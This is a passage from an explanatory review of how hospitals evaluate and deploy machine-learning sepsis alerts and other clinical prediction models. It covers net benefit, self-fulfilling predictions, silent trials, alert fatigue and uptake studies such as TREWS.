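In the sepsis example, a doctor who would act at 5% risk and a nurse who would act at 10% should both want the alert, while a manager who insists on 20% should not. Even if all three agree to use it, the ward still needs a single setting. One compromise is to use two alert levels, with a quick chart review for moderate risk and a bedside visit for high risk. If that doesn't settle the disagreement, a named committee has to decide. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds reflect values and that papers should state the trade-offs behind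 them. Hospitals should also explain these trade-offs to their own staff and patients.

Differences in sensitivity between groups of patients are harder to resolve. In the Boston-area test described in the previous section, the same cut-off detected a much smaller share of sepsis cases in patients under 34 than in patients over 69. A hospital might want to lower the cut-off for younger patients until the sensitivities match. The right choice depends on the risk of the younger patients just below the current cut-off. If their risk is above the agreed threshold probability, the hospital should lower the cut-off for them. If their risk is below it, matching the sensitivities would send nurses to younger patients but not to older patients at higher risk.

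When predicted risks are well calibrated in every group, a single threshold probability applies the same trade-off between missed cases and needless visits to everyone, even if sensitivity differs between groups. A different threshold may be justified for a group that gains more from early treatment or suffers more from unnecessary treatment. If the predicted risks are wrong for a group, the developers should correct them before considering a separate threshold. A separate threshold may also be justified if the label understates a group's need, as in the cost algorithm described earlier, because equal predicted risks then do not mean equal need.

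A single threshold can also miss whole categories of problem. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) simulated alarms for nine symptoms, limited to one alarm per ten treatments overall. Applying a 41% risk threshold to every symptom produced no alarms for anxiety or nausea, which worsened least often. Giving each symptom an equal share of the alarms avoided this but is also arbitrary. A better division would depend on how much each symptom troubles patients and how well doctors can treat it.

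### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit applies one weight to every patient, although a frail 85-year-old and a healthy 30-year-old may have different things to lose. Its defenders reply that the decision curve covers a range of weights. If the model does best across that range, individual preferences don't affect whether to adopt it, and a patient who has time to discuss a decision can still apply a personal threshold to a calibrated risk. Personal thresholds work well for ovarian surgery but less well for a sepsis alert, which goes off before anyone has asked what the patient prefers. A single weight is also harder to justify when one model informs several decisions. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) extends the method to such cases, for example a heart disease model that doctors use both to prescribe statins and to recommend lifestyle changes.

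A more serious problem is alert fatigue. The formula gives the thousandth false alert the same weight as the first, but by then a nurse may have stopped responding to true ones. A hospital can reduce the problem by giving false alerts more weight or by capping their number. Vickers and colleagues also let researchers subtract a fixed "test harm" for the burden of using a model at all. For example, if doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer, assuming the scan was perfectly accurate, the test harm is 1/30, or 0.033. None of these adjustments predicts how quickly staff will lose trust in an alert, so the hospital has to observe that on the ward.

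Critics also point out that the net benefit formula has no term for money. Costs can enter through the threshold, since a doctor who thinks biopsies are expensive may accept fewer of them per cancer found. Wynants and colleagues note that long waiting lists have a similar effect, because each false positive delays treatment for someone who needs it. But a single number that combines pain, staff time and money is hard for others to check. Vickers and colleagues accept that net benefit is a simplification. If it clearly shows that a model is useless, the hospital needs no further analysis. If the result is close, they see a case for a full decision analysis that lists benefits, harms and costs separately.

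*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (2021) analyzes models that prompt palliative care. It links the alert threshold to the share of patients for whom staff have time. Because some patients would have received the care without an alert, it counts only the benefit the model adds to usual practice. The resulting estimate of benefit is smaller than a simpler analysis would give, and probably more realistic.

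## Why accurate predictions may not improve care

Net benefit gives a hospital credit for every patient with sepsis whom an alert flags, but a flag does nothing for a patient by itself. A correct alert leads to a better outcome only if all of the following happen:

1. The alert arrives before staff have recognised the problem.
2. Someone sees it.
3. That person believes it.
4. They do something they would not otherwise have done.
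5. The change in care helps this patient.

The total gain must also exceed the harm that false alerts do to other patients. Old records can show how early an alert would have come, but not how a nurse would have responded or whether the response would have helped.

### From 246 correct alerts to two deaths averted

The example of 10,000 admissions from the first section illustrates how quickly the benefit shrinks. The hypothetical model flags 246 of the 410 patients with sepsis, and the shares below are also invented.

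| Step | Share | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags a patient with sepsis | | 246 |
| Staff have not yet recognised the sepsis | 50% | 123 |
| Staff see the alert, believe it and change what they do | 60% | 74 |
| The change prevents a death (mortality falls by 3 percentage points) | 3% | 2.2 |

About two deaths averted have to be set against 1,630 false alerts, or roughly 740 false alerts for each death. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what staff do when an alert goes off. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (2007) gives a formula for weighing the two:

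net benefit = fall in event rate − treatment rate × T

Here T is the harm of one treatment as a fraction of the harm of one event. If staff respond to 60% of the 1,876 alerts, they make about 1,130 visits, or 510 for each death averted. The alert is worth having if a visit does less than 1/510 as much harm as a death. A fifteen-minute check by a nurse should easily meet that standard, although 510 of them take about 127 hours. Antibiotics might not meet it. If one course in 50 caused a serious reaction that people judged a tenth as bad as a death, the harm would roughly cancel the gain.

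Because the benefit is a product, improving a later step can do more good than improving the model. Raising the model's sensitivity from 60% to 70% would avert 2.6 deaths instead of 2.2, or fewer than 2.6 if staff already knew about most of the extra cases. Getting staff to respond to 90% of alerts instead of 60% would avert 3.3. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review, argues that a model with only slightly better discrimination can still be valuable if it reliably identifies patients whose treatment should change.

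The multiplication leaves some effects out. An alert might speed up treatment even when staff had already recognised the sepsis, and a nurse who answers a false alert might find that the patient is bleeding internally. But nurses might check less often on patients without an alert. Any of these effects could change the number of deaths by more than two, so the calculation is better for finding weak steps than for forecasting how many lives an alert will save.

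### Late, unseen and ignored alerts

The first two steps can fail together. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the Epic model in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The model produced alerts in 2,253 visits by patients with sepsis, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. It produced no alert in another 3,180 visits by patients with sepsis.

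The hospitals displayed the alert only when someone opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, which may explain part of the delay. If nobody was worried about a patient, the score could have been high for hours before anyone saw the alert.

Version 2 seems to warn earlier, judging by the warning times in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. But its AUROC can depend on which order counts as the first sign that doctors suspect sepsis. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, but it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics.

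An alert's effect on care is hard to determine. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates four events: the clinician considers the recommendation, the clinician decides on a treatment, the patient receives it, and the outcome follows. Routine records often include the treatment but not the decision. If the model recommended antibiotics and the patient got none, the doctor may have disagreed, or the patient may have refused. If the patient did get antibiotics, the doctor might have ordered them without the recommendation. A log can show that an alert reached the screen without showing whether anyone read it.

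An overall response rate can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that the same rate can produce different outcomes. Suppose again that nurses respond to 60% of the 1,876 alerts. If they are good at spotting which alerts are right, they might respond to 90% of the 123 patients with unrecognised sepsis and avert 3.3 deaths. If they mostly respond to alerts that confirm what they already suspect, they might respond to only 30% of the 123 and avert 1.1. Clinicians sometimes override a model for good reasons, so a hospital that pushes staff to follow every alert could make care worse.

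Even when clinicians believe an alert, it may not improve care if nobody has decided what they should do in response. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (2022) reports that people often choose the action to pair with a prediction somewhat arbitrarily, or leave the choice to the clinician. It also finds no clear way to get clinicians to weigh a prediction that contradicts their own view. This gap is serious because an alert can be most useful when the clinician does not already agree with it.

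### Why high risk does not mean large benefit

The fifth step, whether the change in care helps, depends on the effect of treatment:

effect of treatment = risk without treatment − risk with treatment

A model trained on ordinary records usually estimates a third risk, which is the risk for similar patients who received whatever treatment their doctors chose. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this the risk "under current care".

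Suppose one patient has a 40% risk of death, mostly from advanced cancer, and early antibiotics would lower it to 39%. Another has a 10% risk, which antibiotics would lower to 5%. A nurse with time for only one visit should go to the second patient, but a model that ranks patients by risk of death would place the first one higher.

Risk is still often a reasonable guide to who will benefit from treatment. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, it lowers a 40% risk by 8 percentage points and a 10% risk by 2. This is a sensible argument for giving preventive heart drugs to the people at highest risk. The argument fails when the treatment does not act on whatever makes the risk high, or when a patient's risk is low only because of the treatment.

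*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a misleadingly low predicted risk. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their methods produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

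Patients with both asthma and pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was effective. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the care that made the risk low.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged them too risky to try on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to correct, but they could not inspect the networks for similar errors. For example, pregnant women might also have a low recorded risk because doctors treat them aggressively. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but they could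 fix that by changing a single weight.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

A test on held-out patients could not have exposed the asthma error, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care. External validation would also miss it at any hospital with the same practice. Caruana (2022) pointed out in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model gets a higher test score for learning such patterns, so correcting them may make it look worse. Caruana also considered the uncorrected model good for health insurers. An insurer may only need to know what will happen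 under usual care, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen if care changed.

Treatment can also make a risk look misleadingly high. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a heart disease model built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for the tablets to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. The likely explanation is that doctors had prescribed the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk but isn't included in the model. The lower prediction is therefore no reason for her to stop taking them.

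Some models are developed without data on the alternative doctors are considering. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of prediction models for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to predict a patient's outcome under each treatment option. Randomised trials are the best source of data for this because they assign treatments at random, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary records need data on every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. For sepsis, that could include why a doctor thought one feverish patient looked worse than another, which few records capture.

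### When a harmful model looks more accurate

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it forecasts. Suppose a model divides 200 patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group of 100 each. When everyone gets treatment, 60 high-risk and 20 low-risk patients die. The hospital then decides that treating the high-risk group is futile and stops, and deaths in that group rise to 90. In the last row of the table, the hospital instead gives the high-risk group extra care that works. All the figures are invented.

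| Care | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | All deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment for everyone | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| No treatment for the high-risk group | 90 | 20 | 110 | 0.85 |
| Extra treatment for the high-risk group | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.62 |

The AUROC in the first row comes from pairing each of the 80 patients who died with each of the 120 who survived, which gives 9,600 pairs. The model ranked 4,800 pairs correctly, with the patient who died in the high-risk group and the survivor in the low-risk group. In another 4,000 pairs, both patients were in the same group, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. When the hospital withholds treatment, 30 more patients die and the AUROC rises to 0.85.

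*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, and the model's prediction of short survival comes true. In practice, doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid burdensome treatment for patients with a poor outlook.

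Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen with both good and bad models. If doctors used to treat everyone, and the treatment helps both groups, withholding it from the group with the worse outlook cannot lower the AUROC. In their simulations, the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The proof covers only two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real practice is more mixed, so a rise in AUROC is a reason to check the death rate but doesn't prove harm.

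Sepsis alerts normally direct more care to high-risk patients, so the last row of the table is closer to their intended effect. In that row, extra treatment prevents 20 deaths, which lowers the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.62. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might therefore switch it off even though it was helping to prevent deaths.

Checking calibration would reveal a change in both cases, since the model predicted a 60% death rate in the high-risk group and the actual rate was 90% in one case and 40% in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it either did not change treatment or changed it only where treatment had no effect on the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

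A model can improve care even if its calibration stays the same after deployment, in at least two situations. First, a survival model may lead doctors to stop a treatment that does not prolong life, which leaves survival unchanged but spares patients the side effects. Second, a sepsis alert predicts the onset of sepsis, but its main purpose is to prevent deaths. Earlier antibiotics might save a patient who still goes on to meet the definition of sepsis, without changing the model's calibration for sepsis.

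Retraining a model can hide the harm it has done. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model on the results, and its prediction for these patients falls to 0%. The new prediction may match the records perfectly, but no one can tell from them how many of these patients ECMO could have saved, even if the technology has since improved.

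*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This requires a record of which decisions the model affected. It also works better if some doctors keep treating patients with a poor predicted outcome, because otherwise the training data will have no recent examples of how such patients do with treatment.

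### If a trial shows benefit, does accuracy still matter?

If a good randomised trial finds that fewer patients die when a sepsis alert is on, a hospital might reasonably ask why it should still care about the AUROC. Survival is what matters to patients, and the trial measured it directly, so the result already reflects the effects of alerts that were late, unseen or ignored. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that trials have shown to work, even though nobody fully understands how.

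Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) partly support this view in *From algorithms to action*. They accept that where a cluster trial (one that randomises groups of clinicians rather than individual patients) is cheap, developers can build an ordinary risk model and run the trial to find out whether using it helps. But they still expect the model to meet the usual accuracy standards first, and they note that the trial would not directly test whether the model's predictions were right.

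A trial could even favour a model that predicts no better than chance. If alerts send nurses to 1,876 patients, the extra attention might help some of them regardless of their scores. If the benefit came only from the extra visits, the hospital could get it without the software by adding a nursing round. A trial that compares the alert with usual care cannot show whether the benefit came from the predictions or the visits, but accuracy figures show whether the model finds patients with sepsis more often than chance would. The illustrative model's alerts include 246 patients with sepsis, compared with about 77 in a random choice of 1,876 patients.

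Accuracy also matters to other hospitals relying on the trial. The four-system study of version 2 showed that a threshold copied from one hospital can produce a very different alert at another. The benefit also depends on how common sepsis is. With the invented shares used earlier, the illustrative model would avert about 0.5 deaths per 10,000 admissions in a hospital where 1% of patients develop sepsis, with more than 3,000 false alerts for each death averted. The alert would look far more worthwhile in a trial at a hospital where sepsis was four times as common.

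An average benefit can hide harm to some patients. Suppose an alert prevents 30 deaths among older patients but causes 5 among younger ones because nurses become less vigilant when no alert appears. A trial would show 25 fewer deaths overall and might include too few younger patients to detect the harm. Statistical validation can suggest which groups might be harmed. For example, Tuttle and colleagues found low sensitivity in patients under 34, which is a reason to examine those patients' outcomes separately, though it doesn't prove that the alert makes them worse off.

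To interpret the model's accuracy after the trial, the hospital needs accuracy figures from before the launch. Balcarcel and colleagues advise also measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model. If the model starts to overestimate risk while clinicians follow it closely, the alerts may be preventing the outcome. If clinicians mostly ignore it, a change in the patients or a fault in the data is a more likely explanation.

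Balcarcel and colleagues also warn that a trial can take years, by which time the patients, treatments or model may have changed. Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model four years after version 1. A trial of version 1 would be weak evidence about version 2 unless someone ran both on the same patients and found that they flagged largely the same people at the same times. Repeating the trial for every update would be impractical, so hospitals will often have to rely on such comparisons.

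Statistical validation also protects patients in the trial. Testing an alert on old records can show that it is no better than chance before anyone loses sleep or has a needless blood test because of it. The pneumonia project shows that a high AUROC is not enough to justify a trial, since its researchers rejected their most accurate models. Before exposing patients to a model, investigators should also look for predicted risks that are low only because past patients were treated, and check that alerts would reach staff early enough to change what they do.

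## Silent running and first use on the ward

Tests on old records can't show how a model performs while a patient's record is still being filled in, or what staff do when an alert appears. Hospitals can study the first in a silent trial, and then the second by switching on the alerts in a few wards.

### The live data feed

During a silent trial, software scores each patient at the planned intervals and stores every score with its time and inputs. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside a hospital's record system, names two faults that such a trial can expose. The first is a broken data link. If the laboratory renames its lactate test, for example, the model may stop receiving lactate results without anyone noticing. The second is a study population that nobody could have identified in real time. If developers excluded patients with a final diagnosis of stroke, the live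 model will still score those patients, because the final diagnosis isn't known at the time of prediction.

If accuracy drops in the silent trial, the hospital can look for the reason by rerunning the model on the same patients with their completed records. Suppose the illustrative hospital runs its sepsis model silently for three months, and 100 patients develop sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 60% on old records, but it flags only 48 of these patients. When an analyst reruns it on the completed records, it flags 59. Most of the gap must come from data that arrived late or that staff corrected afterwards, and faster laboratory reporting might close it. If the rerun had flagged 49, a change in the patients or their care would be a more likely cause.

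A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto led to a large repair of a model that predicts which kidneys will need surgery (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney due to poor drainage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset. In the silent trial, on 523 new kidney scans from 150 children, its AUROC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

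The team considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before scoring them, the AUROC of the image-only model rose to 0.84.

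Because the researchers had used the new images to find the fault, they retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans. In that trial, the model had an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%.

A silent trial sometimes just confirms the earlier figures. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* describes a sepsis model that one health system built for children in the emergency department who had received fluids, were about to move to intensive care and had not yet had antibiotics. In 1,058 silent encounters, its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 60%, much as in testing. The model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a vendor's sepsis model. A model meant for a broader mix of children would be at a disadvantage in such a uniform group, but the hospital wanted help with this group.

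### Counting alerts and deciding whether to go on

According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. The illustrative hospital sees 100 sepsis cases in three months because 4.1% of its patients develop sepsis. A children's emergency department where 0.34% do would need about 29,000 visits to see 100 cases.

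The trial should measure alerts per shift as well as accuracy. *Accelerating health system innovation* explains that Duke's innovation institute uses old records to estimate this count, and the time staff need to evaluate each alert, before a model enters silent mode. The live count can still differ from what people expect because alerts cluster. The illustrative hospital's 1,876 alerts a year come to about five a day, but if most patients arrive in the late afternoon, one evening nurse may get four of them. The count should also reflect any muting rule the hospital plans to use, since muting can change measured accuracy as well as workload.

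Clinicians should then read the notes of a sample of false alerts and missed cases. A "false" alert may be a sepsis case that the label missed, or it may come from a fixable fault. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, a study of live sepsis alerts in a children's intensive care unit, found that routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. The unit was getting more than twice as many alerts as it wanted, often after staff had already identified the sepsis. A chart review in silent mode could have caught these problems before nurses started receiving the alerts.

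The conditions for going on should be in writing before the trial starts. The limits below are invented.

| What to check | Example of a condition |
|---|---|
| Data feed | At least 99% of scheduled scores arrive on time |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity is at least 55% |
| Timing | At least half the correct alerts come before the first treatment order |
| Workload | No nurse gets more than two alerts on nine shifts out of ten |
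| Chart review | No avoidable cause accounts for more than 10% of false alerts |

Setting targets in advance makes it harder for a team to give in to the temptation, after a year of work, to accept whatever its model achieves. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports on an emergency department model whose targets were to find 80% of sepsis patients within an hour of admission and to raise no more than 15 false alerts a day. In 93,733 later visits, the alert found 76.4% of sepsis patients and wrongly flagged 4.7% of patients without sepsis, or about ten false alerts a day. It therefore narrowly missed the first target and met the second.

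Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital group, used a looser standard for Epic's sepsis model. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ochsner validated the model locally for six months outside intensive care and went ahead because the AUROC was no worse than in Epic's own population. That condition guards against a collapse like the one in Toronto, but a model can meet it and still send nurses more alerts than they can handle.

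First live use has a reporting checklist, DECIDE-AI, but silent trials have no agreed standard. A scoping review led by Adelaide University researchers found that teams run silent trials in widely different ways, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials measured things that were not clinically useful, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another scoping review, also describes the methods as variable and not yet standardised. An international group called CANAIRI is writing guidance. Its founding commentary, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), argues that hospitals use silent trials too narrowly and could also use them to check local fairness and involve patients. Until a standard exists, a hospital told that a model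 has been through a silent trial should ask how long the trial lasted and what would have stopped it.

### Is it ethical to hide the warnings?

A serious objection to silent running is that the hospital withholds warnings from its nurses. Suppose that at 02:00 a silent model gives a high score to a patient nobody is worried about, and by morning the patient is in septic shock. On the invented figures in the previous section, an alert that works as hoped averts about 2.2 deaths per 10,000 admissions, so three months of silent running would add about 0.5 expected deaths compared with using the alert.

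A silent trial can be defended because nobody yet knows whether the alert works as hoped. Patients in the trial get the care they would have had without the model. Switching the alert on straight away would produce about 400 false alerts over the same three months, with needless blood tests and antibiotics for some patients and less nursing time for others. Kwong and colleagues argue that researchers have an ethical obligation to test a model first where the risk to patients is minimal. The first version of their own model would have warned surgeons about every child.

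This reply gets weaker as good results come in. Once a model has met its conditions, each further silent month probably withholds something of value, so the trial needs an end date and the wards need to be ready for it. The hospital should also decide in advance who may look at the scores. A researcher who watches them live will feel bound to phone the ward about an alarming score, and after a few calls the trial is no longer silent. The hospital can avoid this by storing the scores unread until patients have gone home.

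Patients may also have a claim to be told about the trial. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that disclosure is a minimum when a trial uses patients' data and may affect clinical decisions. A silent trial shouldn't affect decisions, but first live use will. The Toronto team asked families about AI during its silent period. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported using AI in their care, while others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it.

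### Who gets the alert, and whether it interrupts

Once alerts are live, the hospital has to choose who sees them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a system that sent them to nurses. Nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and would see an alert only after opening the right chart. The nurses also acted as a filter, passing about 55% of the alerts on to a doctor. The Houston hospitals described earlier showed their alerts to doctors who opened a chart, and the median warning time there was zero. The two groups used different models, so we can't attribute their results entirely to who saw the alerts.

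A randomised trial of suicide-risk alerts gives cleaner evidence, because both arms used the same model. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* covers 596 clinic encounters with patients the model rated as high risk. Some clinicians got a pop-up that interrupted their work, and others got a notice that did not. The pop-up led to significantly more face-to-face risk assessments than the notice. The trial did not establish whether those assessments prevented any suicide attempts.

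However, each pop-up makes the next easier to dismiss. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* thought an alert should interrupt only in proportion to how critical the problem is. Administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while the people who received alerts wanted them to change care and improve outcomes.

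Using two levels of warning can limit interruptions. A sepsis model for children on inpatient units had an "Alert" level with a high PPV, which called staff to the bedside, and a more sensitive "Aware" level, which only prompted closer attention. *Sepsis prediction in hospitalized children* describes its validation, including a silent period in 2019. A companion paper with the same main title describes the launch in 2020 and 2021, after the team had rehearsed the workflow in simulations. There were 264 alerts on 173 patients, a rate of 10 per 1,000 patient-days, or about one every three days on a 30-bed ward. Staff completed the expected bedside huddle for 89% of alerts, but the time between emergency transfers due to sepsis did not change.

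### Reading the overrides

Hospitals need to know why staff dismiss an alert. At Ochsner, doctors who declined to start the sepsis protocol had to pick one of four reasons: they did not think the patient had sepsis, treatment was already adequate, the patient was on comfort care, or they were only reviewing the chart. Choosing either of the first two muted the alert for 24 hours. This spares staff repeated alerts, but a patient can develop sepsis during that time, so a shorter period, or an exception for a sharp rise in the score, may be safer.

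Nurses got a separate alert with three questions about infection, vital signs and organ failure. Between March and September 2022, staff at 14 Ochsner sites started 1,959 of these screenings and answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients. They then started the sepsis treatment protocol for 39 of these patients. Another 182 were already receiving appropriate care, so most of these alerts were correct but came after care had begun.

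Fixler and colleagues compare the 39 of 237 (16.5%) favourably with Ochsner, where 8.4% to 12.1% of all alerts led to action. The comparison makes their result look better, because the 237 had already passed a nurse's screen. The 39 are 2% of all 1,959 screenings.

Published response rates often differ in this way. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. The 13%, 55% and 89% in this section cannot be used to rank the three systems, because acknowledging an alert takes one click, passing it to a doctor takes a judgement, and completing a huddle takes several people.

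During first live use, a hospital could collect these measures:

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Time to response | Minutes from the alert to the first recorded examination |
| Share acted on | Alerts followed by the agreed action, counting only patients not yet treated |
| Workload | Alerts per nurse per shift, with a timed sample |
| Errors | Alerts that reached nobody, or the wrong team |
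| Trust | Interviews, and whether response rates hold up after the first months |
| Over-reliance | Delay to antibiotics in sepsis patients who had no alert, before and after launch |

Teams can easily forget the last row because it covers patients who never triggered an alert, such as the 164 missed cases in the example hospital.

### Why staff used the TREWS alert

The best-studied case of high uptake is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins. It shows an icon in the patient list instead of a pop-up, and a clinician then opens a page to confirm or dismiss sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports on two years of its use at five hospitals. Physicians and advanced practice providers evaluated 89% of all alerts, 73% of them within three hours,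 and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The system flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients who met the study's definition of sepsis.

Emergency department staff and people who had handled a TREWS alert before were more likely to respond. Clinicians were less likely to respond promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the past day. When a patient did have sepsis, they were more likely to dismiss the alert if it came in the evening or at night, or if the patient lacked the usual symptoms. This last pattern is unfortunate because doctors most need help with patients who lack the usual symptoms.

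Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than other flagged patients with sepsis. The researchers adjusted for symptoms and severity, but the comparison still can't show that TREWS saved those hours. A doctor who confirms sepsis quickly is usually a doctor who already believes in it, and would probably have ordered antibiotics quickly anyway. The study also had no measure of unnecessary antibiotics. (Two of its authors, and Johns Hopkins, are entitled to income from licensing the system.)

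Interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals help explain the uptake. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that most could not say how TREWS differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly thought it checked readings against fixed limits. This hardly bothered them, and they trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on their own patients, respected colleagues used it, and the developers answered questions and made changes. The hospital had started with the emergency department alone and added the other units about four months later.

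One of those changes delayed the alerts. Clinicians wanted to be able to check an alert at the bedside, so the developers withheld alerts until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. That made the alerts easier to believe, but the survey by Weissman and colleagues suggests that clinicians would often want antibiotics started before the patient meets the full definition of sepsis. When the interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some mentioned trial evidence. Others said they would need to see a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. A silent trial can supply cases in which sepsis followed an alert that no one had dismissed. This is a good reason to show staff those cases before launch.

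Some interviewees feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients and let the tool decide. The interviews can't show how common this was, and they included only people who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk.

### A vendor's model in two children's emergency departments

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluated a commercial sepsis alert in routine use at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, a pop-up prompted the nurse, and clinicians then called a sepsis huddle. The study compared 268,102 visits before the launch with 331,061 after it.

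The model's accuracy was substantially lower than the vendor had reported. The researchers scored it at the threshold the hospitals used, and they no longer counted an alert as a success if it came too late to help. They also cite differences in local workflows, record-keeping habits and patients as reasons why published figures often don't hold at other hospitals. Because sepsis occurs in about 0.3% of visits, even an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would be right for only about one in 20 flagged children.

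| Children with sepsis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number (share of visits) | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Died within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Moved to intensive care | 646 (87%) | 941 (84%) |

Care got a little faster. The first dose of fluids came 16.7 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The interval for antibiotics only just includes no change, running from 19.1 minutes sooner to 0.1 minutes later. The model could have sped up care despite its disappointing accuracy, since a huddle may speed up treatment whenever staff hold one. But the departments may also have been getting faster for other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations.

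The fall in deaths is even harder to interpret. It was not statistically significant, and the figures are compatible with anything from 3.5 fewer deaths per 100 children with sepsis to 0.7 more. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis rose after the launch, so staff may have been finding milder cases, the same problem as in the before-and-after study of Epic's model. Days alive outside intensive care worsened slightly, from 6 to 5.

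The evaluation showed that two busy departments could run the alert and the huddles, with no sign of slower treatment. A study would need about 4,000 children with sepsis in each group to confirm a fall in mortality from 6.1% to 4.7%. These two departments saw about 48 such children a month, so they would need roughly seven years without the alert and another seven with it.

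## Testing the effect on patients

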